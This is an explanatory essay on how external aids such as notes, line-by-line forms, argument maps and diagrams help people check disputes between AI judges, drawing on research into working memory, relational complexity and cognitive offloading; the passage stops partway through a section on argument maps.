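# How far notes, diagrams, rubrics and interfaces help people judge evaluators of AI outputs

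## What makes judgements about judgements hard, and which part of the load can go on paper?

AI developers want to know how good their systems' outputs are, but the systems produce far more text than people can read. Much of the checking is therefore done by AI judges, which are models that score, compare or criticise AI outputs. Judges also make mistakes, so somebody has to test them, which is called meta-evaluation. At some point, a person usually has to look at an output, a judge's assessment of it, and perhaps a second judge's critique of that assessment, and decide who is right.

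A *nested judgement* is a judgement about another judgement. A first-order judgement assesses an output ("this proof is wrong"). A second-order judgement, the simplest nested kind, assesses a first-order one ("the reviewer who called the proof wrong slipped up"), a third-order judgement assesses a second-order one, and so on. People lose track of these layers, much as they do in stories about what one character thinks another believes.

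People usually deal with this difficulty by using an external aid, such as notes, a diagram, a screen that shows the verdicts side by side, a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with scoring rules, that an evaluator applies) or an assisting AI model. Psychologists call it *cognitive offloading* when someone uses physical action or an external tool to reduce the mental work a task demands.

Such an aid should improve accuracy, meaning that the person's verdict is correct. Agreement, meaning that evaluators give the same verdict, is easier to measure but can mislead, since two people with the same faulty notes can agree on a wrong verdict. People may also over-rely on an aid, following it when it is wrong and so doing worse than without it, or under-rely on it, failing to use it when it is right.

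### Three tasks that feel like one

Someone who follows a dispute between two judges has to remember who said what, decide whether a particular evaluator is right, and reach a verdict on the original output. These are separate tasks, although they feel like one. A court stenographer records who said what without judging who is right. A teacher with the answer key knows that a pupil's answer is correct, but still has to work out whether a classmate's criticism of the method is valid. A reviewer can be wrong about a paper that deserves rejection, if the paper's actual error is different from the one the reviewer describes.

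Remembering who said what depends on *working memory*, the small store in which people hold and combine information while thinking. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember word lists of varying length and then tested them on a randomly selected word. Errors rose with the length of the list, mostly because people gave another word from the same list. They very rarely gave a word that had not been on it. In the models fitted to these data, longer lists impaired memory for which word belonged where, but not memory for the words themselves.

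Applying this result to disputes takes a small leap, because it comes from word lists. If it does apply, a person who follows several evaluators will tend to remember the criticisms but attribute them to the wrong critic. That is about the worst error to make in a nested judgement, because "the first judge misread step 3" and "the second judge misread step 3" differ by one word but lead to opposite conclusions. It is also the error that written notes prevent most completely, since one line per judge, with the name at the left, leaves little to mix up.

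Deciding whether an evaluator is right puts a different strain on people. Graeme Halford, a psychologist who studied the limits of reasoning, described it in a University of Queensland news item (1998). Halford said that overloaded decision makers typically have all the knowledge and skill the task requires, but have to integrate too much in a single decision. If Halford is right, a better record of the dispute will not be enough.

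### What a pencil can take over

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) uses mental addition to distinguish storage from processing. To add 79 and 86 in their heads, most people add 9 and 6, keep the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Holding the 5 and the 1 until they are needed is storage. Adding 9 and 6 is processing, because the two numbers together determine the result. Pencil and paper can take over all of the storage, but the person still has to add 9 and 6.

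The theory built on this distinction holds that processing has its own limit, which should be measured by *relational complexity* rather than by a count of items. Relational complexity is the number of interacting variables that a person must consider together in one step of reasoning. Suppose the choice of a restaurant depends only on how much money one has. There are then two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when there is plenty of money than when there is little, neither factor has a fixed effect, so one has to consider three variables together. Hunger adds a fourth if it makes people spend freely except when they are really poor. Formally, a relation among *n* things is a set of *n*-tuples, a subset of S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, and each of the *n* slots is a variable.

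A task is as complex as its hardest step when people use the least demanding strategy available to them. Long tasks can therefore be easy. Counting the peas in a box, for example, takes many steps, but none of them is demanding. Halford and colleagues estimated from studies of recall and visual scanning that people can handle at most about four variables in one step. They called this a soft limit because most studies gave a range of values.

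One of their examples is relevant here because it is nested: "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The sentence has nine common words and stays in full view on the page, yet most readers have to read it several times. On this theory, it is hard because the reader has to work out who saw, who met, who slept, and whom they saw and met all at once, since no verb's subject or object is certain until the sentence ends. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" reports the same three events with the same people, but it is easy to read because each clause settles one relation before the next arrives. Depth of nesting is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends much more on how much of the structure a person can settle before moving on.

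### Splitting the problem

Rewriting the sentence is a case of *segmentation*, which means splitting a problem into steps that are each simple enough to handle and doing them one after another. Not every problem can be split this way, and Halford and colleagues offer a test. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. We can split these facts into two lists, one of who plays which game and one of which game goes with which place. Joining the lists by game gives back the same three facts, so it is enough to consider two variables at a time. But if Mark also played soccer at the school, soccer goes with both places, and joining the lists produces "John played soccer at the school", which is not among the facts. Person, game and place then have to be considered together.

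The same test works on evaluators. If one AI judge is better than another in every subject, a ranking of judges and a separate list of disputed steps are enough. But if one is good at algebra and poor at geometry while the other is the reverse, the ranking doesn't show which judge is better at which subject, and the person has to consider judge and subject together.

*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022) provides evidence that adding steps to a problem slows people down, whereas adding relations they must combine makes them less accurate. Its main question was whether inventing far-fetched analogies warms people up for reasoning. In one experiment, 215 students saw a four-by-four grid in which each of four shapes could appear only once in every row and column, and had to say which shape belonged in a marked cell. Accuracy was 96 per cent when a single row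 or column held the answer, 90 per cent when students had to combine a row with a column, and 60 per cent when they had to combine several rows and columns. Some puzzles also needed two steps, with the result of one feeding the next. Students took longer on those (8.4 seconds against 5.9), but their accuracy was not reliably lower. The grid stayed up for at most 12 seconds and students spent nearly 10 on the hardest kind, so time pressure may explain part of the drop to 60 per cent.

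Another task in the same series had no time limit. Students put letters in order from statements about them and were not allowed to write anything down. They got 9.7 out of 10 on the simpler problems and 9.5 on the more complex ones, which took them over 60 per cent longer. People can build an ordering piece by piece, so they reach the right answer if they have enough time.

Some aids change what the hardest step is, as well as storing information. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, a reply to critics, Halford and his co-authors describe how children work out an order from statements such as "a is bigger than b" and "b is bigger than c". If the children hear the statements once and work in their heads, they have to combine both, since neither alone is enough to place b. If they have blocks and get one statement at a time,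 they can put down a and b, then add c at the end. They then never consider more than one relation in a decision, and they do much better.

Putting a problem on paper can move the difficulty instead of removing it, as a puzzle from the same source shows. Suppose five days after the day before yesterday is Friday; what day is tomorrow? Most people find this maddening. If we number the days from Sunday = 1 and write *x* for tomorrow, the puzzle becomes *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so *x* = 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. The arithmetic is easy, but writing the equation requires seeing how the parts of the puzzle fit together. Similarly, a person who cannot see how a dispute between judges breaks into questions will not find out by taking notes on it, though someone else could draw up the questions beforehand.

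### Packing things together, and what gets lost

The other way around the limit is *conceptual chunking*, which collapses several related items into one. This lightens the load but hides how the items relate. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables, but a driver reads it off a dial as one number, which is enough for most purposes. To work out what happens to the velocity if the car covers the same distance in half the time, however, one has to unpack the number into its three variables again. Halford and colleagues point out that people reach very abstract ideas this way, moving from velocity to acceleration and from acceleration to force, without ever handling more than four variables at once. Chunks take experience to form, and having them is a large part of expertise.

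A score for an AI judge, such as "right 80 per cent of the time", is a chunk in this sense, and so is the word "disputed" next to a step. Both are handy, but they omit which material the judge gets wrong and what the dispute is about. Some chunks lose no information. For example, if the same judge issued every verdict in the pile, one can drop the judge's name from each line.

People who can neither split a problem nor pack it may solve an easier one instead. Halford and colleagues compare this to a researcher who runs an experiment with three factors and analyses them two at a time, which gets most of the findings right but misses the one that depends on all three. With nested judgements, the easier problem might be "which judge sounds surer?" or "who spoke last?" Solving it would often give the right answer, so the person would rarely have reason to notice the substitution.

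### The experiment with everything in view

The theory predicts that if the limit is on processing, it should remain even when people have nothing to remember. Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested this prediction with statistical interactions shown as bar graphs.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is a two-way interaction, a difference between two differences, and it takes four bars to show. If that difference is greater for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way and takes eight bars. If that in turn depends on whether the cakes are rich or low-fat, the interaction is four-way and takes sixteen. Each added factor with two values doubles the number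 of bars and adds another level of comparison. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes Halford's description of the four-way case as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars". This structure is fairly similar to a judgement about a judgement about a judgement. It is also hard to split into parts, because someone who looks only at the iced cakes will describe them correctly but miss how they differ from the plain ones.

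Thirty academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science took part, all used to reading this kind of data. They saw the graphs with an unfinished description and had to complete it to match the graphs. The experimenters timed them and, after each problem, asked how confident they were. The main comparisons set two smaller interactions against one larger one with the same number of bars and about as many words, so that the amount of material would not explain the result.

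Accuracy, speed and confidence fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes participants as saying "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track". Since they had the graph in front of them, they were probably losing their half-finished comparisons of the bars.

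The last experiment in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* gave the cake problems to 86 students with little prior knowledge of interactions. The text and graphs stayed on the screen until the student answered. Across both groups, students correctly answered 92 per cent of the problems with pairs of two-way interactions, against 84 per cent of the matching three-way problems. They correctly answered 84 per cent of the problems with pairs of three-way interactions, against 72 per cent of the matching four-way problems. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. Accuracy therefore fell gradually rather than collapsing, and students who had seen a few worked examples still solved most of the four-way problems. The experiment included no five-way problems.

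Both experiments are evidence against the idea that laying everything out is enough. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of aid, because a fixed graph is fairly passive. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* attributes some of people's well-known trouble with probabilities to the paper questionnaires researchers give them. It reports five experiments in which people did substantially better with materials that let them interact with the statistical information. Someone who could move the bars about, or write "bigger for iced" beside a finished comparison, might do better than the thirty academics did.

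### How firm is the number four?

The estimate that people can handle four variables at once is not very firm, partly because Halford and colleagues have counted variables in two ways. In 1998 they counted the outcome as well as the factors, so a three-way interaction had four dimensions. They supported their estimate with a small survey that asked researchers for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence; ten said two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way. By 2005 they counted a four-way interaction as having four variables. A difference of one is large when the estimate is only four. The 1998 estimate also relied on studies of how many items people recall or scan at once, and on a disputable argument that such items are equivalent to variables in a relation.

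The developmental psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that segmentation and chunking serve as loopholes. If people do well on a task that looks complex, the theorist can always say that they must have split it into steps or packed several variables into one. The theorists reply that variables which interact cannot be handled one at a time, and that one should establish how people actually do a task before counting its variables. That is a fair answer for the interaction problems, where researchers have established this. Nobody has a verified account of how people judge AI judges, so any count of variables for that task, including the one below, is provisional.

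Pascual-Leone's model of working memory allows seven units, but the number is still unsettled. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare this model with a rival that allows four, and they ask in their subtitle whether the answer depends on what one is counting. The exact number probably matters less for designing aids than the fact that people become less accurate with each additional variable they have to consider together, even when the information is in view. The loss is already measurable at three and four variables.

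### A dispute about step 3

Suppose a model answers a mathematical question in five steps. An AI judge marks step 3 as invalid, and a second judge marks that verdict as based on a misreading of the step. A human then has to decide whether the second judge is right. The first judge's verdict is a first-order judgement, the second judge's is second-order, and the human's is third-order. The difficulty of the human's decision depends almost entirely on whether they can check step 3.

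| What the human has to settle | If the human can check step 3 | If the human cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Is step 3 valid? | Work through it and write down yes or no | Infer it from what the judges say |
| Is the first judge's verdict right? | Compare it with the line above | Weigh that judge's reliability and reasons against the second judge's |
| Did the first judge misread the step? | Compare that judge's description with the text | Weigh the same things again, for a different question |
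| Does the answer stand? | If step 3 fails, see whether the answer depends on it | Carry over all the doubt from above |

Each line in the middle column is a small comparison that draws on the text or on a line already filled in, so the nested judgements become a sequence. Paper is well suited to this. If a third judge accused the second of misquoting the first, that would add one more line but no new kind of difficulty. Keeping the lines separate also helps people distinguish between whether the first judge misread step 3 and whether step 3 is invalid, which they could easily confuse. The first judge may have misread the step, as the second judge says, and the step may still be invalid. Then the second judge is right about the first, the first is right about the step, and the answer might still hold because nothing in it depended on step 3.

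In the right-hand column, by contrast, the human has to combine four things into a verdict, namely the reliability of each of the two judges and the quality of each judge's reasons. The 1998 method also counts the verdict, which makes five variables. These variables interact, because a plausible reason is weak evidence when it comes from a judge that produces plausible reasons for everything.

Arithmetic can help with part of this. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 steps like this one are invalid. The first judge flags 80 per cent of the invalid steps (240) and 20 per cent of the valid ones (140), so 240 of the 380 flagged steps, or 63 per cent, are invalid. The second judge objects to 70 per cent of the mistaken flags (98) and 30 per cent of the correct ones (72). Of the 170 flagged steps that draw an objection, 72, or 42 per cent, are invalid. The objection therefore makes a flagged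 step more likely to be valid than invalid, and each line of the calculation takes only one multiplication or division. Segmentation is thus possible even for someone who cannot follow step 3 at all, provided that the rates are known. Learning the rates requires a meta-evaluation on steps that somebody could check.

Now suppose the two judges are built on the same model and share its blind spots, so the second objects to only 30 per cent of the mistaken flags (42 of them). The step is then invalid in 72 of the 114 cases where the second judge objects, which is 63 per cent again, so the human has learned nothing from the objection. Whether to believe the second judge depends on how often both judges make the same errors, which cannot be worked out from two separate reliability scores. The calculation also leaves out the reasons the judges wrote. To adjust the earlier estimate of 42 per cent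 for these reasons, a human has to decide how much a good argument should count from this judge, about this kind of step, against that opponent, and so again has to weigh everything at once.

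## What do notes gain, and what do they cost?

A person still has to do that weighing, but notes can help them keep the judges and their reasons organized. Psychologists have measured how much this helps, mostly by giving people more information than they can remember and letting them write some of it down.

### Ten letters and a pen

In a typical experiment, reported in *Offloading items from memory*, Morrison and Richmond (2020) had 114 students listen to strings of two, four, six, eight or ten letters, read at about one letter a second. The students repeated each string aloud in order as soon as it ended. They did 30 strings from memory alone and 30 with pen and paper that they could use if they wished. A string was marked correct only if every letter was right and in the right place.

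Writing helped a great deal with the long strings. Students who wrote down at least one string of a given length did better on the strings they wrote down than on those they did from memory. The gain was 0.73 standard deviations for six letters, 1.48 for eight and 1.31 for ten, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. There was no reliable gain with four letters. With two letters, students did worse when they wrote, though only 39 ever did so. Morrison and Richmond suspect that writing takes a little attention away from listening, and that this is noticeable only when writing has no benefit to offset it.

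People still made mistakes on strings they had written down. In Risko and Dunn's earlier experiment with the same task, about two thirds of such mistakes came from faulty or incomplete copying, and the rest from misreporting a correct note. Copying is probably harder in a dispute between AI judges, because a person taking notes on a critique has to paraphrase it. Software that fills in each judge's verdict and exact words would remove copying errors, but people could still misread the notes.

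### Why a team might require a record

Burnett and Richmond (2026), in *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, combined the results of many experiments on offloading. Offloading helped more when experimenters required it than when people could choose whether to do it. The measured benefit was also larger in experiments that tested the same people with and without the aid than in those that compared separate groups.

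In their second analysis, they looked at how much people's scores differed. Offloading brought the scores closer together, again more so when it was compulsory. The effect was also stronger for adults than for children, and for remembering to do something later than for recalling past information.

When people who check disputes between AI judges can choose whether to take notes, the quality of a check depends partly on who gets the case. Requiring a record, such as the line-by-line form for step 3 above, should make quality depend less on the checker and help people who would benefit from notes but wouldn't otherwise take them.

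This argument has two weaknesses. When everyone can see the answer, nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, so scores have little room to differ, which may explain some of the narrowing. People can also agree without being accurate, since the whole team may overlook a question that the form leaves out.

The evidence is mixed on whether to require records only from people with poor memories. Morrison and Richmond found that students with a smaller working memory neither wrote things down more often nor gained more from having pen and paper. Richmond, Burnett and colleagues, in *Individual differences in prospective and retrospective memory offloading*, describe earlier findings on working memory and offloading as conflicting.

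### What people forget when the screen remembers

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) tested what people remember after relying on an aid instead of their own memory. Students saw pictures of everyday objects in a grid on a tablet and rebuilt the arrangement in a second window. Only one window was open at a time, so students could either memorise several pictures before switching or offload by going back to the original after every one or two. Each of the three experiments had 172 participants.

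In the first experiment the patterns had twelve pictures, and half the students had to wait two seconds whenever they opened the original. Students who didn't have to wait opened it 3.6 times per pattern, against 2.3 times for the others. They also finished faster, in 49 seconds rather than 55, even after subtracting the waiting time. Both groups made very few mistakes, so the gain was in speed rather than accuracy.

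The students then took a surprise test in which they rebuilt the patterns from memory, choosing from the original pictures and an equal number of new ones. Those who had copied without waiting put 5.9 of the twelve pictures in the right place, against 7.1 for those who had waited. The two groups were much closer in how many of the original pictures they picked out (10.6 and 10.9). The students who hadn't waited were therefore worse mainly at remembering which picture went where, which resembles Oberauer's finding with word lists.

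In the second experiment, which used eight pictures, the researchers told half the students to expect a memory test. These students opened the original less often than the others, took three or four seconds longer per pattern, and later placed about one more picture correctly.

The third experiment used twelve pictures again and directly controlled the offloading. Half the students could copy as they liked, while the other half could place only one picture each time they looked at the original. Within each half, some students knew about the test and some did not.

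| How students copied | Expected a test? | Seconds per pattern | Pictures later put in the right place, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they liked | No | 43 | 4.7 |
| As they liked | Yes | 45 | 5.2 |
| One picture per look | No | 35 | 1.8 |
| One picture per look | Yes | 45 | 4.2 |

Students who had to offload as much as possible and saw no reason to remember anything remembered very little. Expecting a test more than doubled their score, but they spent ten seconds longer on each pattern. They then did nearly as well as the students who copied freely, although they still recognised somewhat fewer of the pictures. People who offload still seem able to learn the material if they have a reason to and take the time.

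Among students who could copy as they liked, announcing the test did not reliably change how much they looked or remembered, unlike in the second experiment. Grinschgl and colleagues therefore draw no strong conclusion about whether people offload less when they expect a test.

An overseer who has every verdict on screen will probably work faster, but will forget who argued what by the afternoon. Forgetting does little harm if the overseer can still check the record when a colleague asks. It matters more if the overseer is supposed to notice that one judge has made the same odd mistake in three cases. A team that requires records could tell people in advance that they will have to explain some verdicts from memory, and give them extra time.

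Notes may also weaken people's memory skills over time. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports new research suggesting that people who rely on reminders get less chance to learn to remember without them.

### Lost notes and altered notes

Forgetting offloaded material becomes a problem when the notes disappear. According to the review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. Researchers can test this by letting people use their written lists for several rounds, taking the last list away without warning, and comparing them with people who knew beforehand that they would have to rely on memory.

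Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, found that relying on notes that then became unavailable made people recall fewer of the words on a list and more of certain words that had not been on it. They discuss this as a difference between memory for the gist and memory for the exact words. An overseer who has lost the notes on step 3 would probably remember only the gist of the dispute.

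A record that stays available but changes is harder to deal with, because nothing alerts the reader. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, had students type a list of about twenty spoken words into a computer file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while the students counted backwards by sevens. Afterwards, they used the file to write down the words they had heard, and rated their confidence in each. The first three lists went normally, but during the fourth pause a researcher secretly added a word to the file.

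All 72 students in the first experiment copied out the added word. When it was in the middle of the list, their average confidence that they had heard it was 79 per cent. When it was at the top, their confidence was 46 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the real words. The researchers then told students that they might have added a word and asked them to pick it out. Only 28 per cent could do so when the word was in the middle and 53 per cent when it was first, compared with about 5 per cent expected from guessing.

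People also came to remember the added word as one they had heard. In the second experiment, 40 students took a further test without the file. They accepted the added word as part of the last list 60 per cent of the time, about as often as words they had really heard (66 per cent). In the third experiment, with 120 students and new lists, these figures were 48 and 70 per cent, so people could tell the difference to some extent. In the same test, they accepted only 4 per cent of new words that had never been in the file. While they still had the file, 78 per cent had accepted the added word.

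These students had no reason to suspect tampering, and the words on each list were unrelated, so an extra one didn't stand out. Each student also saw only one altered list, which makes the figures noisy. Average confidence in a word added to the middle was 79 per cent in the first experiment and 50 per cent in the second. But the students had typed the list themselves less than a minute earlier, so someone who returns to a file on two AI judges after a week would probably notice less.

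In the first experiment, 17 of the 36 students with an added word at the top of their list copied it out but rated their confidence in it as zero. Asking only for the words would have missed this doubt. Overseers' records could likewise include an "I remember this" column, and a line that nobody remembers would be worth checking against the original. This check requires an original that neither the overseer nor the AI systems under review can edit.

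### Deciding what to write down

People make some of these choices fairly sensibly, writing more down when there is more to remember and less when looking things up is slow. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people who could save some word pairs on a computer for use in a later test saved the most difficult ones. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* applies an economic view to differences between people, in which the less room someone has in memory, the greater the burden of filling it and the more they stand to gain from writing things down.

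People have to estimate how much they will remember, and they are bad at it. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* calls such estimates "highly erroneous" and cites a meta-analysis that found no correlation between how good people think their memory is and how good it is. Yet in several tasks, people with less confidence set more reminders, whatever their actual ability. The review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (2023) concludes that reminders are highly effective, but that individuals have stable, systematic biases in how they use them.

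Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, measured how far people's choices were from the best ones available to them. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. A few circles appeared briefly in colour, which meant that when their turn came they had to go to the side of that colour. People could remember this and earn 10 points for each correct circle. Or they could move the circle next to its side straight away, as a reminder, and earn between 2 and 9 points. The break-even price for a reminder is

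10 × (accuracy from memory) ÷ (accuracy with reminders).

Someone who gets 60 per cent right from memory and everything right with reminders should therefore use reminders when each correct answer with them earns more than 6 points, and memory when it earns less.

In the first experiment, with 164 people, those without training expected to get 47 per cent right from memory but got 65 per cent. With reminders they got 97 per cent. On average, reminders broke even at about 6.7 points, but these people began to prefer them at about 5.1, so they gave up points for help they didn't need. Training consisted of five practice rounds in which people predicted how well they would do from memory and then saw their actual score. The gap between the break-even point and the point at which people began to prefer reminders was 0.8 points in the trained group and 1.6 in the untrained group.

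The second experiment split the training into its parts, with 416 people in four groups. This time the average bias towards reminders did not shrink, and it was slightly larger with the full training than with none. But people's distance from their own ideal, in either direction, did shrink, from 2.4 points without training to 2.0 with all of it. Making predictions without seeing the results did not reliably help. Once people had seen their scores, telling them outright that they had over- or underestimated themselves brought no further benefit.

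This is decent evidence for a small effect. Ngai and Gilbert did not preregister the analysis of distances, and the overall difference between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance, although the trend across them was significant. But five rounds of practice take little time or effort. A team could try the same thing by asking new overseers to predict how well they will remember which judge made which criticism, and then testing them.

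Changing what people believe about their memory may not change how much they offload. In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020) used fake feedback to tell some of their 159 students that they had done worse than most others on memory tests, and to tell others that they had done better. The feedback changed how the students rated their memories but had no effect on how much they offloaded in a copying task, even though those told they had done worse reported relying more on offloading. So asking overseers whether they use their notes is a poor way to find out.

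### Text that stays put

People need notes partly because of how they receive information. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect* (Chen, Allen and colleagues, 2026) connects research on notes with the *transient information effect*, a finding from education that people learn less when information disappears before they have processed it. Spoken explanations and slides that replace one another cause this effect because the learner has to hold the earlier part in mind while taking in the next.

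One of their examples is solving (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* for *a*. A beginner has to consider the symbols together with the rules of algebra to find even one legal move. With the equation on paper, they can look back at *c* while deciding what to do with *d*, but they may not be able to follow if somebody reads it aloud. An experienced mathematician treats the whole equation as a single chunk, so having it on paper hardly matters. Permanent text should therefore help most when the parts of a problem interact and the reader is new to it.

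Chen and colleagues regard transience as a design problem and note-taking as the learner's solution to it. In disputes between AI judges, the designer can often spare the overseer from copying things down by keeping the disputed step, the verdict and the critique side by side on the screen. The overseer does need to copy them if each new chat message pushes the last one out of view, or if the debate is read aloud. Even permanent text has the drawback for memory described above, and Chen and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the usual assumption in their field that permanence always helps learning.

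They also describe a gap in the research on offloading, which has mostly used simple tasks such as remembering letters, words or positions. An exception is an earlier experiment by Burnett and Richmond, in which people learned about medical conditions. The option to take notes helped both younger and older adults, but the experiment still measured how much they remembered. In their meta-analyses, Burnett and Richmond cite a study of jurors' memory and decisions in complex trials, which is closer to oversight, but most of the other works they cite are about recall or reminders.

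In the letter task, a complete note is the correct answer, and the person only has to read it out. A complete note of a dispute contains two incompatible answers, and the person still has to choose between them. The large gains with eight and ten letters are therefore good evidence that notes would help an overseer keep track of who said what, but very little evidence that notes would help the overseer side with the right judge.

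## When do diagrams help people reason?

Notes are usually a list, while a diagram can also show how the items relate to one another. People overseeing AI judges often need to know these relationships, because a criticism matters only if it applies to the claim it is aimed at and nobody has answered it.

### The same information with less searching

The classic account of why diagrams help is Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They call two representations *informationally equivalent* if a person could construct each from the other. The two are also *computationally equivalent* if the same things are quick and easy to work out from both. A text and a diagram can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent, because they arrange their contents differently. A text puts items in a sequence, so each is next to only the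 items before and after it, while a diagram places items on a plane, where any number of them can share a location.

Larkin and Simon divide problem solving into finding the relevant items (search), recognising that they fit a rule (recognition) and applying the rule (inference). One of their examples is a physics problem with two weights, three pulleys and some ropes, in which seven easy inferences lead from the first weight to the second. They imagined a solver that goes through a list of facts about the ropes and pulleys in order, and counted 138 items it would have to look at. When they attached the same facts to places in a diagram, the solver never had more than two neighbouring places to choose from, and its few false starts failed immediately.

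The last inference from the list required reading the most items, 31. It holds only if no other rope supports the second weight, and confirming that means reading the whole list, whereas in a drawing one can just look at the weight. These counts come from a model, so they indicate where a diagram could save effort but not how much people actually save.

Diagrams also show things that a text doesn't mention. In a geometry problem, a line might cross two parallel lines, forming eight angles that the text doesn't name. Anyone who draws the lines can see all eight and pick out the pair needed for the proof.

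These savings depend on the reader. A strong chess player sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only empty squares. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may not know how to get conclusions out of them. Their account did not settle why graphics help in general. *External Cognition*, a later review, repeats a 1992 complaint that researchers had shown many times that pictures help people understand texts, without a clear idea of the mental processes involved.

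### One argument, written and mapped

Suppose someone writes up a dispute over a mathematical answer as follows:

> The answer should fail, because step 3 divides by *x*, which could be zero, and because the last line has the wrong units. The second judge objects that *x* cannot be zero, since step 1 takes its logarithm. The question asked for the units used in the last line. Step 1 actually takes the logarithm of *x* + 1, which is defined when *x* is zero.

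An *argument map* lays out the same content as claims with their supports and objections. Most maps use boxes and arrows, but indentation is enough for a small one:

- Claim: the answer should fail.
  - Support: step 3 divides by *x*, which could be zero.
    - Objection: *x* cannot be zero, since step 1 takes its logarithm.
      - Objection: step 1 takes the logarithm of *x* + 1, which exists when *x* is zero.
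  - Support: the last line has the wrong units.
    - Objection: the question asked for those units.

To tell from the paragraph whether the first reason survives, a reader has to notice that the last sentence answers the second sentence, and that the sentence between them is about something else. On the map, the reader follows a single branch to its end. The objection about zero has a reply beneath it and the objection about units has none, so as things stand the first reason holds and the second reason fails. A reader of the paragraph has to reread all of it to confirm that nobody defended the point about units, which is the same problem the pulley solver has with the last rope.

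The map doesn't show whether step 1 really takes the logarithm of *x* + 1, so the reader has to look at step 1 itself. A map also doesn't remove the need to weigh together things that interact, and people ran into this limit even with bar graphs in view.

### Keeping several possibilities in view

Larkin and Simon thought that the choice between text and diagram affected search and recognition more than inference. Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, tested whether diagrams could help with inference too. In one of their problems, participants had to say what follows from two premises. The first is that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both. The second is that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both.

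If Julia is in Atlanta, both statements are true whether or not each man is in the city named for him, which makes four possibilities. If she is somewhere else, Raphael must be in Tacoma and Paul in Philadelphia, which makes a fifth. So the answer is that Julia is in Atlanta, or else both men are in the cities named. Bauer and Johnson-Laird were testing the theory that people reason by imagining situations that fit what they know, and go wrong when they have to keep several in mind. If each "or" rules out "both", only two situations are possible, so the problem should be easier, as it proved to be.

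In Bauer and Johnson-Laird's first experiment, some people got the problems in words and others got diagrams. The diagrams used ovals for cities and an icon for the kind of "or", which was a square if both alternatives could be true and a crossed circle if not. People with diagrams drew correct conclusions 28 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for people with words. Bauer and Johnson-Laird concluded that the icon was one more symbol to interpret. The diagrams also never showed the possibility that somebody was outside a city, so people still had to imagine the alternatives.

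The second experiment used a diagram that displayed them. It showed a path with gaps. Each person was a shaped piece, each city was a slot of matching shape, and participants had to work out which pieces would complete the path. If two things could not both be true, the piece for each had an attachment that blocked the other's slot. Forty-eight Princeton undergraduates without training in logic took part, half with diagrams and half with words. Those with diagrams were right 74 per cent of the time and took 99 seconds per problem, while those with words were right 46 per cent and took 135 seconds. It made no difference whether the problems were about people in cities or about switches and lights.

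The experiment was small, and it turned a logic problem into something like a jigsaw, which is possible for few real disputes. But the contrast with the icons is useful for designing displays for overseers. The dispute about step 3 has four possible cases, because the first judge may or may not have misread the step, and the step may or may not be invalid. An arrow labeled "disputes" from the second judge to the first resembles the icon that failed, because the overseer still has to think of the cases. Four boxes to cross off, one for each case, would be closer to the path with slots.

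### What readers gain from a finished map

An argument map can represent far more kinds of reasoning than a path with slots, and a fairly large controlled study has now tested people reading such maps. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 204 people answer 15 questions each. For each question, people gave their own answer, saw an AI model's argument for an answer, and could then change theirs. Five of the 15 arguments supported a wrong answer. About half the participants saw the arguments as interactive maps, with supports and objections in different colours and branches that they could open and close. The rest saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points.

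About half of each group had verbal problems, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues. The others had visual problems, in which they chose the figure that completes a pattern. The map had opposite effects on the two:

| Map compared with text | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right answer despite a wrong argument | 13 points more often | 23 points more often with text |
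| Rejected a correct argument | No reliable difference | 19 points more often |
| Time per question | No reliable difference | 28 seconds, against 37 with text |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

On the verbal problems, people with maps also followed a wrong argument 14 percentage points less often. On the hard ones, they followed wrong arguments 20 points less often and corrected them 18 points more often, but the maps made no reliable difference on the easy ones.

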